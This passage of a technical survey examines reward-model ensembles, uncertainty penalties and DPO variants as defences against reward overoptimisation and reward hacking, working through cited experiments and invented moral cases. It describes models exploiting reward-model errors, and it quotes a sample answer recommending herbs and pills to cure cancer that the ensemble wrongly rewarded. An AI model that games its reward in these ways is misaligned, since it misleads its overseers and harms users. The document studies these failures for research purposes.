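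Zhang and colleagues defend their reliance on the embedding by arguing that pretraining on vast amounts of text produces widely applicable representations, whereas the head's weights depend closely on the preference data. Most of the uncertainty should therefore lie in the head. This is plausible for many tasks. But their theorem, which assumes an infinitely wide network, limits the error to their uncertainty plus a constant, and they drop the constant when comparing answers. Their score therefore cannot show when the embedding has made the error larger in one case than in another by leaving out something morally relevant.

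Different backbones may leave out different information, so a developer could add a Bayesian head to backbones from several families and flag a case if any head is very uncertain. Each extra signal adds false flags. With four signals, the developer can keep the total false-flag rate on familiar cases at or below about 5% by setting each threshold so that 1.25% of familiar cases exceed it. The same method can combine Bayesian heads with ensemble disagreement and a distance score. It will still miss a case if every backbone leaves out the decisive fact.

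### Choosing members by their errors

Errors that all members of an ensemble share do not show up in their disagreement. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that, without further assumptions, nothing else in the members' scores can reveal these errors either. Choosing members for their independence therefore requires judgements from outside the ensemble.

People should supply those judgements. Kim and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as right when it makes the same mistakes. A language model used to label moral cases could therefore miss the errors it shares with the ensemble.

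The developer first trains candidates from several families on the same comparisons and drops any that do poorly on familiar cases. The remaining candidates then score moral cases from topics held out of training, each with a panel of human judges. Splitting the panel at random into two halves, with vote shares $v^{(1)}$ and $v^{(2)}$, prevents chance variation in the votes from looking like a shared error. For candidates $j$ and $k$ with predicted probabilities $q_j$ and $q_k$, the developer calculates

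$$c_{jk} = \text{average of } \big(q_j - v^{(1)}\big)\big(q_k - v^{(2)}\big), \qquad \hat\rho_{jk} = \frac{c_{jk}}{\sqrt{c_{jj}\,c_{kk}}}.$$

Afrin and Shihab prove that the noise cancels on average if the two reference measurements have independent errors. Any bias that both measurements share will remain.

The developer starts the ensemble with the most accurate candidate, then adds the competent candidate whose errors have the lowest average correlation with those of the existing members. In an invented example, the ensemble already includes a Llama-based reward model with 72% accuracy and a squared error of 1 on the held-out topics.

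| Candidate | Accuracy on familiar cases | Squared error on held-out topics | Error correlation with first member | Squared error of the pair's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Llama-based model | 72% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-based model | 71% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-based model | 70% | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.73 |
| Small, old model | 55% | 3.0 | 0.1 | 1.09 |

The small model has the most independent errors, but adding it would make the average worse than the first member alone. It would also disagree with the others about many familiar cases. With a minimum accuracy of, say, 68%, the developer would exclude it and add the Qwen-based model. Since more accurate models tend to share more errors, a rule based only on correlation would favour weak candidates.

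The developer repeats the step with the remaining candidates. Afrin and Shihab restate the earlier formula for the error of an average as an effective number of independent judges. Five judges count as 1.1 independent ones if their correlation is 0.9 and as 1.7 if it is 0.5. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives a corresponding limit on accuracy. Its formula implies that if each model is right 75% of the time, combining any number of them gives an accuracy of at most 76% with a correlation of 0.9 and 83% with a correlation of 0.5.

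Related methods have worked for other purposes. *Dynamic Optimizations of LLM Ensembles with Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) selects language models whose errors have low correlation, which avoids testing every possible ensemble. Ten candidates can form 1,013 ensembles of two or more models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) adds reward models one at a time, choosing the one that brings the ensemble's predictions closest to the recorded vote shares. The gains tapered off at around six models.

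The developer should not base the choice on small differences in correlation. With 200 independent cases, an estimated correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05, and cases from the same topic are not fully independent. The lowest estimate is also likely to be low partly by luck, so the developer should test the new ensemble on topics not used in the selection.

In that test, the developer sets a new disagreement threshold from familiar cases and counts how many novel cases exceed it. Suppose adding the Qwen-based model makes the average score more accurate, but the ensemble flags fewer novel cases because its members now disagree about so many familiar ones. The developer can then include that model in the average and leave it out of the disagreement calculation.

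## Penalising disagreement in answer selection and reinforcement learning

Besides sending flagged cases to a person, a developer can lower the reward of any answer that the ensemble's members score very differently, so that the system avoids it. This can be done during training or answer selection. In experiments on general instructions and summaries, the penalty has reduced overoptimisation. But it only steers the system from one answer towards another, so it doesn't affect the system's choice when every possible answer to a request is equally uncertain.

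### Two ways to optimise against a reward

Best-of-$n$ selection returns the highest-scoring of $n$ answers without changing the language model. A larger $n$ raises the chance of finding a good answer, but also of finding a bad one that the reward model overrates.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To keep it from drifting too far from the original model, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute this divergence, they divide each answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the original, take the logarithm, and average over the new model's answers. For best-of-$n$ selection, the usual formula for the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 3.2 for 64 answers and 8.4 for 12,500.

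Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the new model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the same probability for the original model. For each prompt, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. This objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

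Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

In the case of the dead father's will, the reward model scored approving the change at 1.8 and declining at −0.7. Suppose the original model approves 10% of the time and otherwise declines. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of approval by $e^{2.5} \approx 12$, which raises its probability to 58%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability rises to 94%. If the reward is wrong, a smaller $\beta$ makes the model act on the error more often.

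### Conservative rules

The simplest way to combine $K$ reward models is to use their mean score $\bar r$. Conservative rules give a lower reward when the members disagree. One takes the lowest member's score, $\min_k r_k$. Others subtract an uncertainty penalty, which is a multiple $\lambda$ of either the variance or the standard deviation across members:

$$\bar r - \lambda\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \bar r - \lambda \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)^2}.$$

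In an invented example, five members score three answers to the family's request. Answer A speaks as the father and approves the change, and it scores 4.5, 1, 2, 0.5 and 2. Answer B declines and offers to collect what he wrote about the house, and it scores 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.3. Answer C is a warm message in the father's voice that tells the family to do whatever they think best. It invents a dead man's consent, but suppose all five members wrongly favour it, with scores of 2.5, 2.4, 2.6, 2.5 and 2.5.

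| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 1.30 | 2.40 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1.05 | 1.49 | 2.50 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.62 | 1.36 | 2.44 |

The mean ranks A above B because one member's score of 4.5 outweighs the others' lower scores. The three conservative rules all rank B above A. Once the language model can also write C, every rule ranks C first.

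The choice between variance and standard deviation affects how the developer sets $\lambda$. Doubling every score doubles the mean and the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a $\lambda$ that multiplies the variance has to be retuned if the scale of the scores changes.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules from a single formula. They imagine an opponent who can shift weight towards the members with low scores but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the new weights and the old. The lowest average reward the opponent can reach, including the payment, is

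$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e^{-r_k/\beta}\Big).$$

As $\beta$ grows, the penalty for shifting weight increases and the result approaches the mean, while as $\beta$ falls towards zero, the result approaches the minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. The developer could therefore derive $\lambda$ from the $\beta$ of the KL penalty instead of tuning it separately, although Hahami and colleagues note that the two uses of $\beta$ need not have the same value.

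With $\beta = 1$, the multiplier on the variance is 0.5, as in the table. The exact formula then gives A 1.38 and B 1.49, so it also ranks B higher. With $\beta = 0.25$, the multiplier is 2, and A's penalised mean falls to −1.8, even though no member scored A below 0.5. The exact formula gives A 0.87. A variance penalty can thus push an answer's score below the lowest score any member gave it. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the members could justify such a score.

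The same paper shows that one standard Bayesian treatment gives the formula with both minus signs removed, which raises the reward of uncertain answers instead of lowering it. This version would score A at 3.08 and B at 1.51. The argument for lowering the reward is that optimisation searches for high scores, so it tends to find the answers that the reward model overrates.

### Tests against an artificial judge

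*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported the first systematic test of conservative rules on language models. Paying people to judge answers throughout training would be expensive, so the researchers followed a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges. The gold model, which had 7 billion parameters, labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

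Each ensemble was a finetune ensemble of five members trained on identical data, differing only in their random seeds. In some runs the researchers flipped a random 25% of the labels, because human annotators in comparable projects agree only about 60–75% of the time.

In best-of-$n$ selection with 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean score still led to overoptimisation, but selecting by the minimum score or with a variance penalty did not, even with 12,500 answers per prompt.

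For reinforcement learning, the researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that improves the language model in many small steps. Without a KL penalty, using the minimum or the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented overoptimisation without a noticeable loss in quality, and the gold score stayed stable when they extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the language model so much that its final gold score was much lower.

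The next table helps separate how much of this came from the penalty and how much from averaging. It gives the share of prompts on which the ensemble's answer got a higher gold score than a single reward model's when the labels were noisy.

| Reward | Best-of-$n$, 7M members | Best-of-$n$, 1.3B members | PPO, 7M members | PPO, 1.3B members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57.7% | 72.3% | 50.8% | 56.2% |
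| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 61.3% | 73.8% | 59.0% | 63.1% |

Averaging accounts for most of the gain in best-of-$n$ selection. In PPO, the penalty adds seven or eight percentage points, though the standard deviations across the single models are over three points. With noisy labels, the spread across ensemble members grew to about two and a half times its initial size when PPO optimised the mean, but by only about 20% when PPO optimised a mean with a variance penalty.

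In one set of five reward models, only the one with the highest validation loss didn't lead to overoptimisation. A developer who picked the model with the lowest validation loss would still have had the problem.

The sample answers show that the variance penalty can reduce repetition but does not always prevent factual errors. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a language model trained against one reward model named the right airport, then repeatedly said it was a major hub. The model trained with the penalty wrote a more varied answer but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive south. The small language model may have lacked the correct information, but the ensemble did not effectively discourage it from making up a distance.

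Experiments with artificial labels probably overstate how well ensembles work. Flipping labels at random adds noise but no bias. If the gold model prefers one answer with probability 0.9, flipping a quarter of the labels lowers the probability that the label favours that answer to $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, so it still wins most comparisons. With enough data, every member would learn the right order, and averaging removes much of the noise that remains. Human judges, however, often make the same mistakes as each other. If most of them overrate comforting answers, every member learns to do so too, and neither averaging the scores nor penalising disagreement helps.

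Like Gleave and Irving's oracle, a gold model can't reveal mistakes that the small models share with it. Eisenstein and colleagues, who trained on human preferences, found that even separately pretrained ensemble members still shared errors.

The same caution applies to ensembles that share a backbone. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three linear heads on one fine-tuned backbone and used the lowest of their scores. The reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model was a 6.7-billion-parameter model from the same family. In PPO, the three heads did about as well as three complete reward models, with less memory and training time. This is surprising if heads on one backbone share most of their errors. One possible explanation is that the gold model shared some of those errors too.

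### Standard-deviation penalties and filters

The KL penalty has a weakness that an uncertainty penalty might correct. During training, the algorithm usually calculates the KL term for one answer at a time, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Suppose the original model gives a bad answer a probability of 2% and the new model gives it 1%. The logarithm is −0.69, so subtracting the term *adds* $0.69\beta$ to the reward when the new model writes that answer. If the reward model also overrates the answer, no term in the calculation offsets the error.

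Zhai and colleagues therefore subtract from the reward a multiple of the standard deviation across their LoRA ensemble. They also square the logarithm in the KL term so the term can't become a bonus. They tested the method on summaries with a 1.3-billion-parameter language model and on dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter one.

On summaries, training against the ensemble's mean score still led to clear overoptimisation, even though the researchers had trained the members to differ. Adding the penalty eliminated the overoptimisation and kept the members' disagreement within a narrow range. The gold score went up while the ensemble's score went down. On both tasks, the full method achieved far higher gold scores than ordinary training against a single fine-tuned reward model.

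The evidence for the dialogue result is weaker because the gold model had only 3 billion parameters, fewer than the reward models it was used to check. The researchers chose it because it had been trained on more data. However, the dialogue reward models were trained on human preferences without relabelling, so this test avoids one of the problems with artificial labels.

A developer can penalise only the answers whose uncertainty exceeds a set limit, rather than lowering every reward in proportion to uncertainty. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) do this in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* with 8-billion-parameter reward models that output a mean and a variance for qualities such as helpfulness. In PPO, they penalised answers whose predicted variance was above a threshold. Without the penalty, the trained model beat the starting model in 60.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. All three thresholds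 they tried improved on this, and the loosest did best because the stricter ones left too few answers to learn from.

They also tried filtering in a method that trains on pairs of the model's own answers, ranked by the reward model. Training on all the pairs made the language model worse, but training on only the half with the lowest uncertainty made it better than a model trained with a different reward model that was designed to match the starting model.

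In both experiments the uncertainty came from one model's predicted variance, which represents how much human ratings vary. Lou and colleagues also built an ensemble of three such models and found that its scores were more accurate where the members agreed. They used arithmetic as a substitute for unfamiliar input, because language models are bad at it, and found that the members disagreed more on it. They did not report using this disagreement as a filter in training, so the training gains aren't evidence about ensembles.

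A filter on predicted variance would also work badly on moral data. It would remove contested cases, such as the lie to the dying father, because people rate them differently, and the language model would then get no guidance on them. Answer C would pass the filter if the reward models predicted that everyone would like it.

These researchers trained only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) suggests prompting language models for uncertainty estimates and building these into the training objective, instead of training an ensemble. The accuracy of those estimates would depend on how well the prompted model detects the limits of its own knowledge.

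### Discounting by disagreement among value models

Value models in the reinforcement-learning sense can also disagree about an action. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the value of each action by a factor that grows with this disagreement:

$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{1 + \lambda\big(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\big)}.$$

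Here $\mu$ is the average estimate of five value models for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\sigma_m$ is their standard deviation. The term $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the rewards that three simulated annotators give, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. The agent picks the action with the highest $J$.

The main tests use small grids where an agent looks for a goal worth 10 points. A trap on the way gives the agent 4 points per visit, though visits are harmful under the true objective. On the smallest grid, an ordinary agent visited the trap 16.2 times on average, and one that calculated both kinds of uncertainty without acting on them visited it 13.5 times. Discounting by the value models' disagreement alone reduced the average to 4 visits, discounting by the annotators' disagreement alone reduced it to 9, and using both reduced it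 to nearly zero.

This test is easier than it looks because the three annotators disagree at the trap by design. One gives it a stable, roughly correct reward, another a moderately attractive one, and the third a wildly varying one. If all three had given the trap the same attractive reward, they would have produced no signal. The figure of 4 for the value models alone is therefore more relevant here.

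The paper's numbers are also hard to reconcile. For the largest grid, one table lists 10 trap visits for the new method in the last 100 episodes, and another lists 274. Both tables show a reduction of more than 90% compared with an ordinary agent.

Ordinary agents controlling a simulated walking robot scored about 350, while the new method scored about 110, close to the score of a reference robot with a steady gait. Singha interprets the higher scores as a sign that the ordinary agents exploited flaws in the simulator, which may be right, though high scores don't prove it.

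Unlike subtraction, division can reward disagreement when an action's estimated value is negative, because dividing a negative value by a larger number brings it closer to zero. Suppose one action has a value of −3 and no uncertainty, and another has a value of −4 and a denominator of 2. The second action scores −2 and is chosen because the value models disagree about it, even though it is worse on average. Singha's proofs that the rule penalises uncertainty assume non-negative values. Moral choices between two harms could easily violate that assumption, unless the developer first shifts every value above zero.

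### Why a penalty does not react to a novel situation

Suppose the uncertainty about an answer has two parts, $u(x,y) = c(x) + v(x,y)$. The first is the same for every answer to the prompt, and the second depends on the answer. If the developer subtracts $\lambda u$ from the mean reward, the exact solution becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(\bar r(x,y) - \lambda v(x,y))/\beta}\; e^{-\lambda c(x)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{(\bar r(x,y') - \lambda v(x,y'))/\beta}\; e^{-\lambda c(x)/\beta}}.$$

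The factor $e^{-\lambda c(x)/\beta}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and the trained model answers exactly as it would if $c(x)$ were zero. Best-of-$n$ selection is also unaffected, because subtracting the same number from all $n$ scores doesn't change which is highest.

A novel moral case may well have a large $c(x)$. If nobody has judged whether a program can speak for the dead, the members' scores may vary widely for every answer, whether it approves, declines or falls somewhere in between. Suppose this adds 3 to the variance of both A and B. With a multiplier of 0.5, their penalised means fall from 1.05 and 1.49 to −0.45 and −0.01. B still scores higher, so the system gives the family the same answer as before.

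Penalising the standard deviation can give a worse result. The variances of A and B are now 4.9 and 3.02, and their standard deviations are 2.21 and 1.74. Subtracting the standard deviations gives −0.21 for A and −0.24 for B, so the rule switches to A. This happens because the same difference in variance produces a smaller difference in standard deviation when both variances are large. An unfamiliar request can therefore make this rule less cautious in choosing between answers.

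Afrin and Shihab prove a related result about best-of-$n$ selection. An error common to all answers makes the winning score too high without changing which answer wins, so only errors that vary from answer to answer affect the selection. If the tails of these errors are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the selected answer is on average at most $2\sqrt{2v\log n}$ worse than the best of the $n$, where $v$ bounds the variance of the error in the ensemble's average. Going from 64 answers to 12,500 raises this limit by half. Averaging over several ensemble members lowers the limit much less if their errors are highly correlated.

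The cancellation depends on the system having to respond to the prompt it gets. A robot that learns to discount uncertain rewards can avoid an unfamiliar region because its actions determine which states it reaches. An assistant has little control over what people ask. It might steer a long conversation away from an unfamiliar topic, but when a family asks about their father's will in the first message, every answer it could give responds to that request.

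A system can react to a case's unfamiliarity only if something flags the case. The developer therefore has to keep the ensemble running after training and flag each request on which its models disagree by more than a set threshold. Hahami and colleagues mention a 2026 method that sends uncertain cases to a stronger language model. That model could share the ensemble's errors on moral cases, so sending those cases to a person would be safer.

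The developer could also build the flag into the selection step by adding an option to refer the request to a person, with a fixed score such as 1. On an ordinary request, B's penalised mean of 1.49 is above that score, so the system answers. On the unfamiliar one, B's penalised mean is −0.01, so the system refers the family to a person. Uncertainty common to all the answers now affects the choice, because it lowers their scores but not the referral's. The referral score is in effect a threshold, and using it requires scores with a fixed zero, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't supply.

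### The cost to unusual answers

A good answer could also get the scores that made A look suspicious. Suppose a woman asks for help with a eulogy for a father who beat her. The training data contain many eulogies, nearly all warm, so a conventional tribute gets the same scores as B, between 1.3 and 1.7. Another answer says that she doesn't have to give a eulogy and offers to help her write something honest if she wants to. Some members score it very high and others don't, so it gets the same scores as A. If people would prefer this second answer, the plain mean chooses correctly, unlike all three conservative rules.

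The KL penalty further disadvantages unusual answers. If the original model writes the tribute 50 times as often as the honest answer, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the trained model writes it about 18 times as often under the mean reward and about 120 times as often under the variance penalty.

Penalising disagreement also favours vague answers. Advice to weigh both sides and talk to someone you trust fits almost any moral question, so the ensemble members' training data probably included it often, and they learned to give it similar scores. The penalty could therefore teach an assistant to be non-committal on the questions where people most need help. Nobody appears to have measured this effect on moral questions.

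Experiments on other tasks suggest that this drawback is real. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may be too conservative about good answers close to the training data, and they suspect it discourages the language model from trying unusual outputs, good or bad. Coste and colleagues warn that taking the minimum score can reduce quality. In Singha's grid, the agent that used both kinds of uncertainty found the goal only after about 400 of 500 training episodes.

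The developer can recover some of the answers that the penalty suppresses by asking people to judge them. A judgement could change the outcome most for answers with a high mean and a wide spread, and the optimistic version of Hahami and colleagues' formula would rank these first. If people favour the honest answer to the eulogy request, the members' scores should converge on a high value and the penalty will shrink. The developer should collect such answers from the original language model, because one trained with the penalty will seldom write them.

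## Penalising disagreement in direct preference optimisation

Many developers train language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers that people have compared and needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) lists Llama 3 and the open model OLMo among the projects that use it. DPO has no explicit reward from which to subtract an uncertainty penalty, so the developer has to build the penalty into the loss.

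### The language model as its own reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the exact solution to the KL-regularised objective, which gives the best language model $\pi$ for a known reward. Solving the same equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term is the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y)$. It is positive for answers that training has made more probable and negative for answers that training has made less probable. The second term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two rewards. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, let the implicit margin be $\hat m = \hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)$. DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(\hat m)$, the usual reward-model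 loss with implicit rewards in place of scores. Its gradient is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\hat m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y^- \mid x)\big].$$

The weight $\sigma(-\hat m)$ sets the size of the update. At the start of training, the language model is identical to the original, so every margin is zero and every weight is 0.5. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the answer that admits losing the book and halves the probability of the lie. With $\beta = 0.5$, the margin is $0.5 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.69$ and the weight falls to 0.33.

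Rafailov and colleagues tested language models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at summarising, dialogue and controlling sentiment.

A single language model gives each answer only one implicit reward, so there is no disagreement to measure. The margin between two answers' implicit rewards can't replace it, because at the start of training that margin is zero for familiar and unfamiliar pairs alike. The uncertainty estimate must therefore come from outside the model, usually from an ensemble of reward models. This makes DPO somewhat more complicated, but the ensemble only has to score each training answer once, before training begins.

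### Deriving the penalised loss

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, repeat the derivation with a lower reward. Let $u(x,y)$ be the uncertainty about an answer. Replacing $r$ by $r - u$ in the objective changes the best language model to

$$\pi_u(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_u(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y) - u(x,y))/\beta}.$$

Solving for the reward gives

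$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_u(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z_u(x) + u(x,y).$$

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels $Z_u$ again and leaves the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat m + \Delta_u\big), \qquad \Delta_u = u(x,y^+) - u(x,y^-).$$

The weight in the gradient becomes $\sigma(-\hat m - \Delta_u)$. When the margin is zero, an uncertainty of 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.1 for the rejected one lowers the weight from 0.50 to $\sigma(-0.4) \approx 0.40$. Swapping the two uncertainties raises the weight to about 0.60. Equal uncertainties cancel, whether both are 0.1 or both are 5, just as uncertainty common to all answers cancels in reinforcement learning.

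The penalty also changes where training stops if the data contain many votes on the same pair. If 90% of judges prefer one answer, ordinary DPO stops at a margin of $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, and a $\Delta_u$ of 0.4 lowers this to 1.80. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by 81 without the penalty and by 36 with it.

But preference datasets often contain just one vote per pair, and the loss then keeps falling as the margin grows. Fisch and colleagues prove that if no answer appears in more than one pair and the model is flexible enough, DPO reaches its minimum only at an infinite margin. Such a minimum can give the preferred answers almost no probability and put nearly all of it on text that no judge has seen. They point out that $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches this result but doesn't change the result. Neither does $\Delta_u$,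 because adding a constant to an infinite margin leaves it infinite. With one vote per pair, the penalty therefore only slows training on some pairs and speeds it up on others.

### Houliston and colleagues' variants and results

Because the uncertainties can cancel, Houliston and colleagues also propose adding their sum inside the sigmoid instead of their difference. Their preferred variant multiplies the reward by $e^{-u/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss is then

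$$-\log\sigma\big(e^{u(x,y^+)/\tau}\,\hat r(x,y^+) - e^{u(x,y^-)/\tau}\,\hat r(x,y^-)\big).$$

The two $\log Z_u$ terms now have different multipliers and no longer cancel, so the researchers assume that $Z_u$ is close to 1 and drop them. This approximation depends on the rewards' zero point, because adding a constant to every reward would change $Z_u$.

They describe two more variants without reporting results for them. One adds the estimated probability that the rejected answer is actually better. The other needs no reward model and uses the entropy of the language model's own answers.

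If both answers in a pair have the same uncertainty $u$, the multiplicative loss is ordinary DPO with $\beta$ multiplied by $e^{u/\tau}$. This keeps the language model closer to the original on uncertain pairs, but the same factor multiplies the gradient. At the start of training, when every margin is zero, uncertain pairs therefore get larger updates than under ordinary DPO.

The experiment used a public set of about 161,000 pairs of conversations with an assistant, collected by Anthropic. The researchers trained an ensemble of five reward models from GPT-2, each on a random 90% of the pairs. The ensemble scored the preferred answer higher in about two thirds of test pairs. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on the preferred answers and trained it further with either DPO or a penalised loss. The next table gives the ensemble's average score for each model's answers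 and for the preferred answers in the dataset. Percentages show the strength of the penalty.

| Source of the answers | 500 test prompts | 50 most uncertain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answers in the dataset | 0.306 | −0.350 |
| Fine-tuned model before DPO | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Difference penalty, 30% | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| Difference penalty, 50% | −0.015 | −0.086 |
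| Sum penalty, 30% | 0.042 | −0.349 |
| Multiplicative penalty, 30% | 0.099 | −0.083 |

The multiplicative penalty closed about a third of the gap between DPO and the preferred answers on the full set of prompts. With standard errors of about 0.01, that gain is probably not due to the choice of prompts. The penalised model's scores also fell less than DPO's when the researchers varied the randomness of the answers. However, DPO barely improved on the fine-tuned model, so it was a weak baseline.

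A bigger problem is that the same ensemble supplied both the penalty and the scores. In one test prompt, a user asks which herbs can cure cancer. The dataset's preferred answer warns against using herbs and scored 0.65. A model trained with a difference penalty recommended a list that included Vyvanse pills and something called "Lampshade", and scored 3.13. A model trained with a sum penalty claimed that herbs block harmful chemicals in the throat. It scored 1.96, and the spread across the ensemble was only 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the warning. The ensemble members therefore shared a serious medical error, and it was counted as a success in the evaluation.

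The researchers may not have tested the difference penalty fairly. For their ensemble statistics, they convert the two scores in each pair into probabilities that add up to one. If one member raises the first probability by 0.1, it must lower the second by 0.1, so both answers have the same spread. The average spreads that the paper reports for preferred and rejected answers agree to nine decimal places. If the researchers calculated the training penalties in the same way, $\Delta_u$ was only rounding error, which their rescaling of the penalty could have magnified.

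Equal spreads would also make the multiplicative penalty equivalent to a larger $\beta$. At 30% strength, a pair with average uncertainty would have a $\beta$ of 0.78 instead of 0.6, and the researchers tried only 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 when tuning ordinary DPO. A useful control would shuffle the uncertainties among the pairs. If the gain remained, it would not have come from identifying the uncertain pairs.

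The penalty must also be on the same scale as the implicit rewards, which grow during training. Houliston and colleagues rescale it in every batch. A developer could instead set $u$ to the mean score minus the robust reward that Hahami and colleagues derive. This $u$ is never negative, because they prove that the robust reward never exceeds the mean, and it is already in the reward models' units.

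### Distilling a set of reward models

Fisch and colleagues use reward models to supply the target of training. For two answers, their distillation loss is

$$\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \hat r(x,y_1) + \hat r(x,y_2)\big)^2.$$

It trains the language model to match the reward model's margin, which is always finite, so the implicit margin has no reason to grow without limit. To allow for mistakes in the reward model, they consider a set $S$ of plausible ones and look for the language model that maximises

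$$\min_{r \in S}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\Big\} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The expression in braces is the improvement over the original model, so the arbitrary constants in the members' scores cancel. In practice, the researchers train the language model on each batch to match whichever reward model in $S$ is closest to the language model's current margins, and add a term that keeps the language model near the original.

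They prove that the practical rule and the worst-case objective have the same solution, but this can fail for a small set of opposed reward models. Suppose the original model approves the change to the dead father's will half the time. One reward model gives declining a margin of 2, and another gives approving a margin of 1. A shift in either direction lowers the expected reward under one of them, so the worst-case objective leaves the model at 50%. With $\beta = 1$, however, the language model closest to the original that exactly fits either reward model approves 73% of the time. If $S$ also contained every weighted average of the two reward models, one average would have a margin of zero and the two solutions would agree.

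The researchers tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They relabelled the data with an oracle reward model, then selected training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The ensemble had five reward models, trained on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. When longer summaries won in no more than half the pairs, the ensemble generally did best, and all the distillation methods beat DPO. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model did best. An ensemble of checkpoints from one training run did not improve results.

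On dialogue data without an added bias, the difference was small. A Google language model acting as judge chose the ensemble-trained model in 49.7% of comparisons and the DPO model in 46.9%.

For distillation, the set $S$ of reward models must contain at least one good approximation to the true reward. If $S$ is too small, it may not contain one. If it is too varied, any change to the language model will lower the reward under some member, so training will leave the model unchanged. The penalised loss requires the reward models' spread to be larger where their errors are larger, but none of them has to be right, because the human label determines which answer to favour.

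Fisch and colleagues could build a suitable set because they knew that length was the problem and could vary it. A developer who doesn't know which moral feature the training data leave out cannot deliberately train a member that accounts for it.

### Later methods

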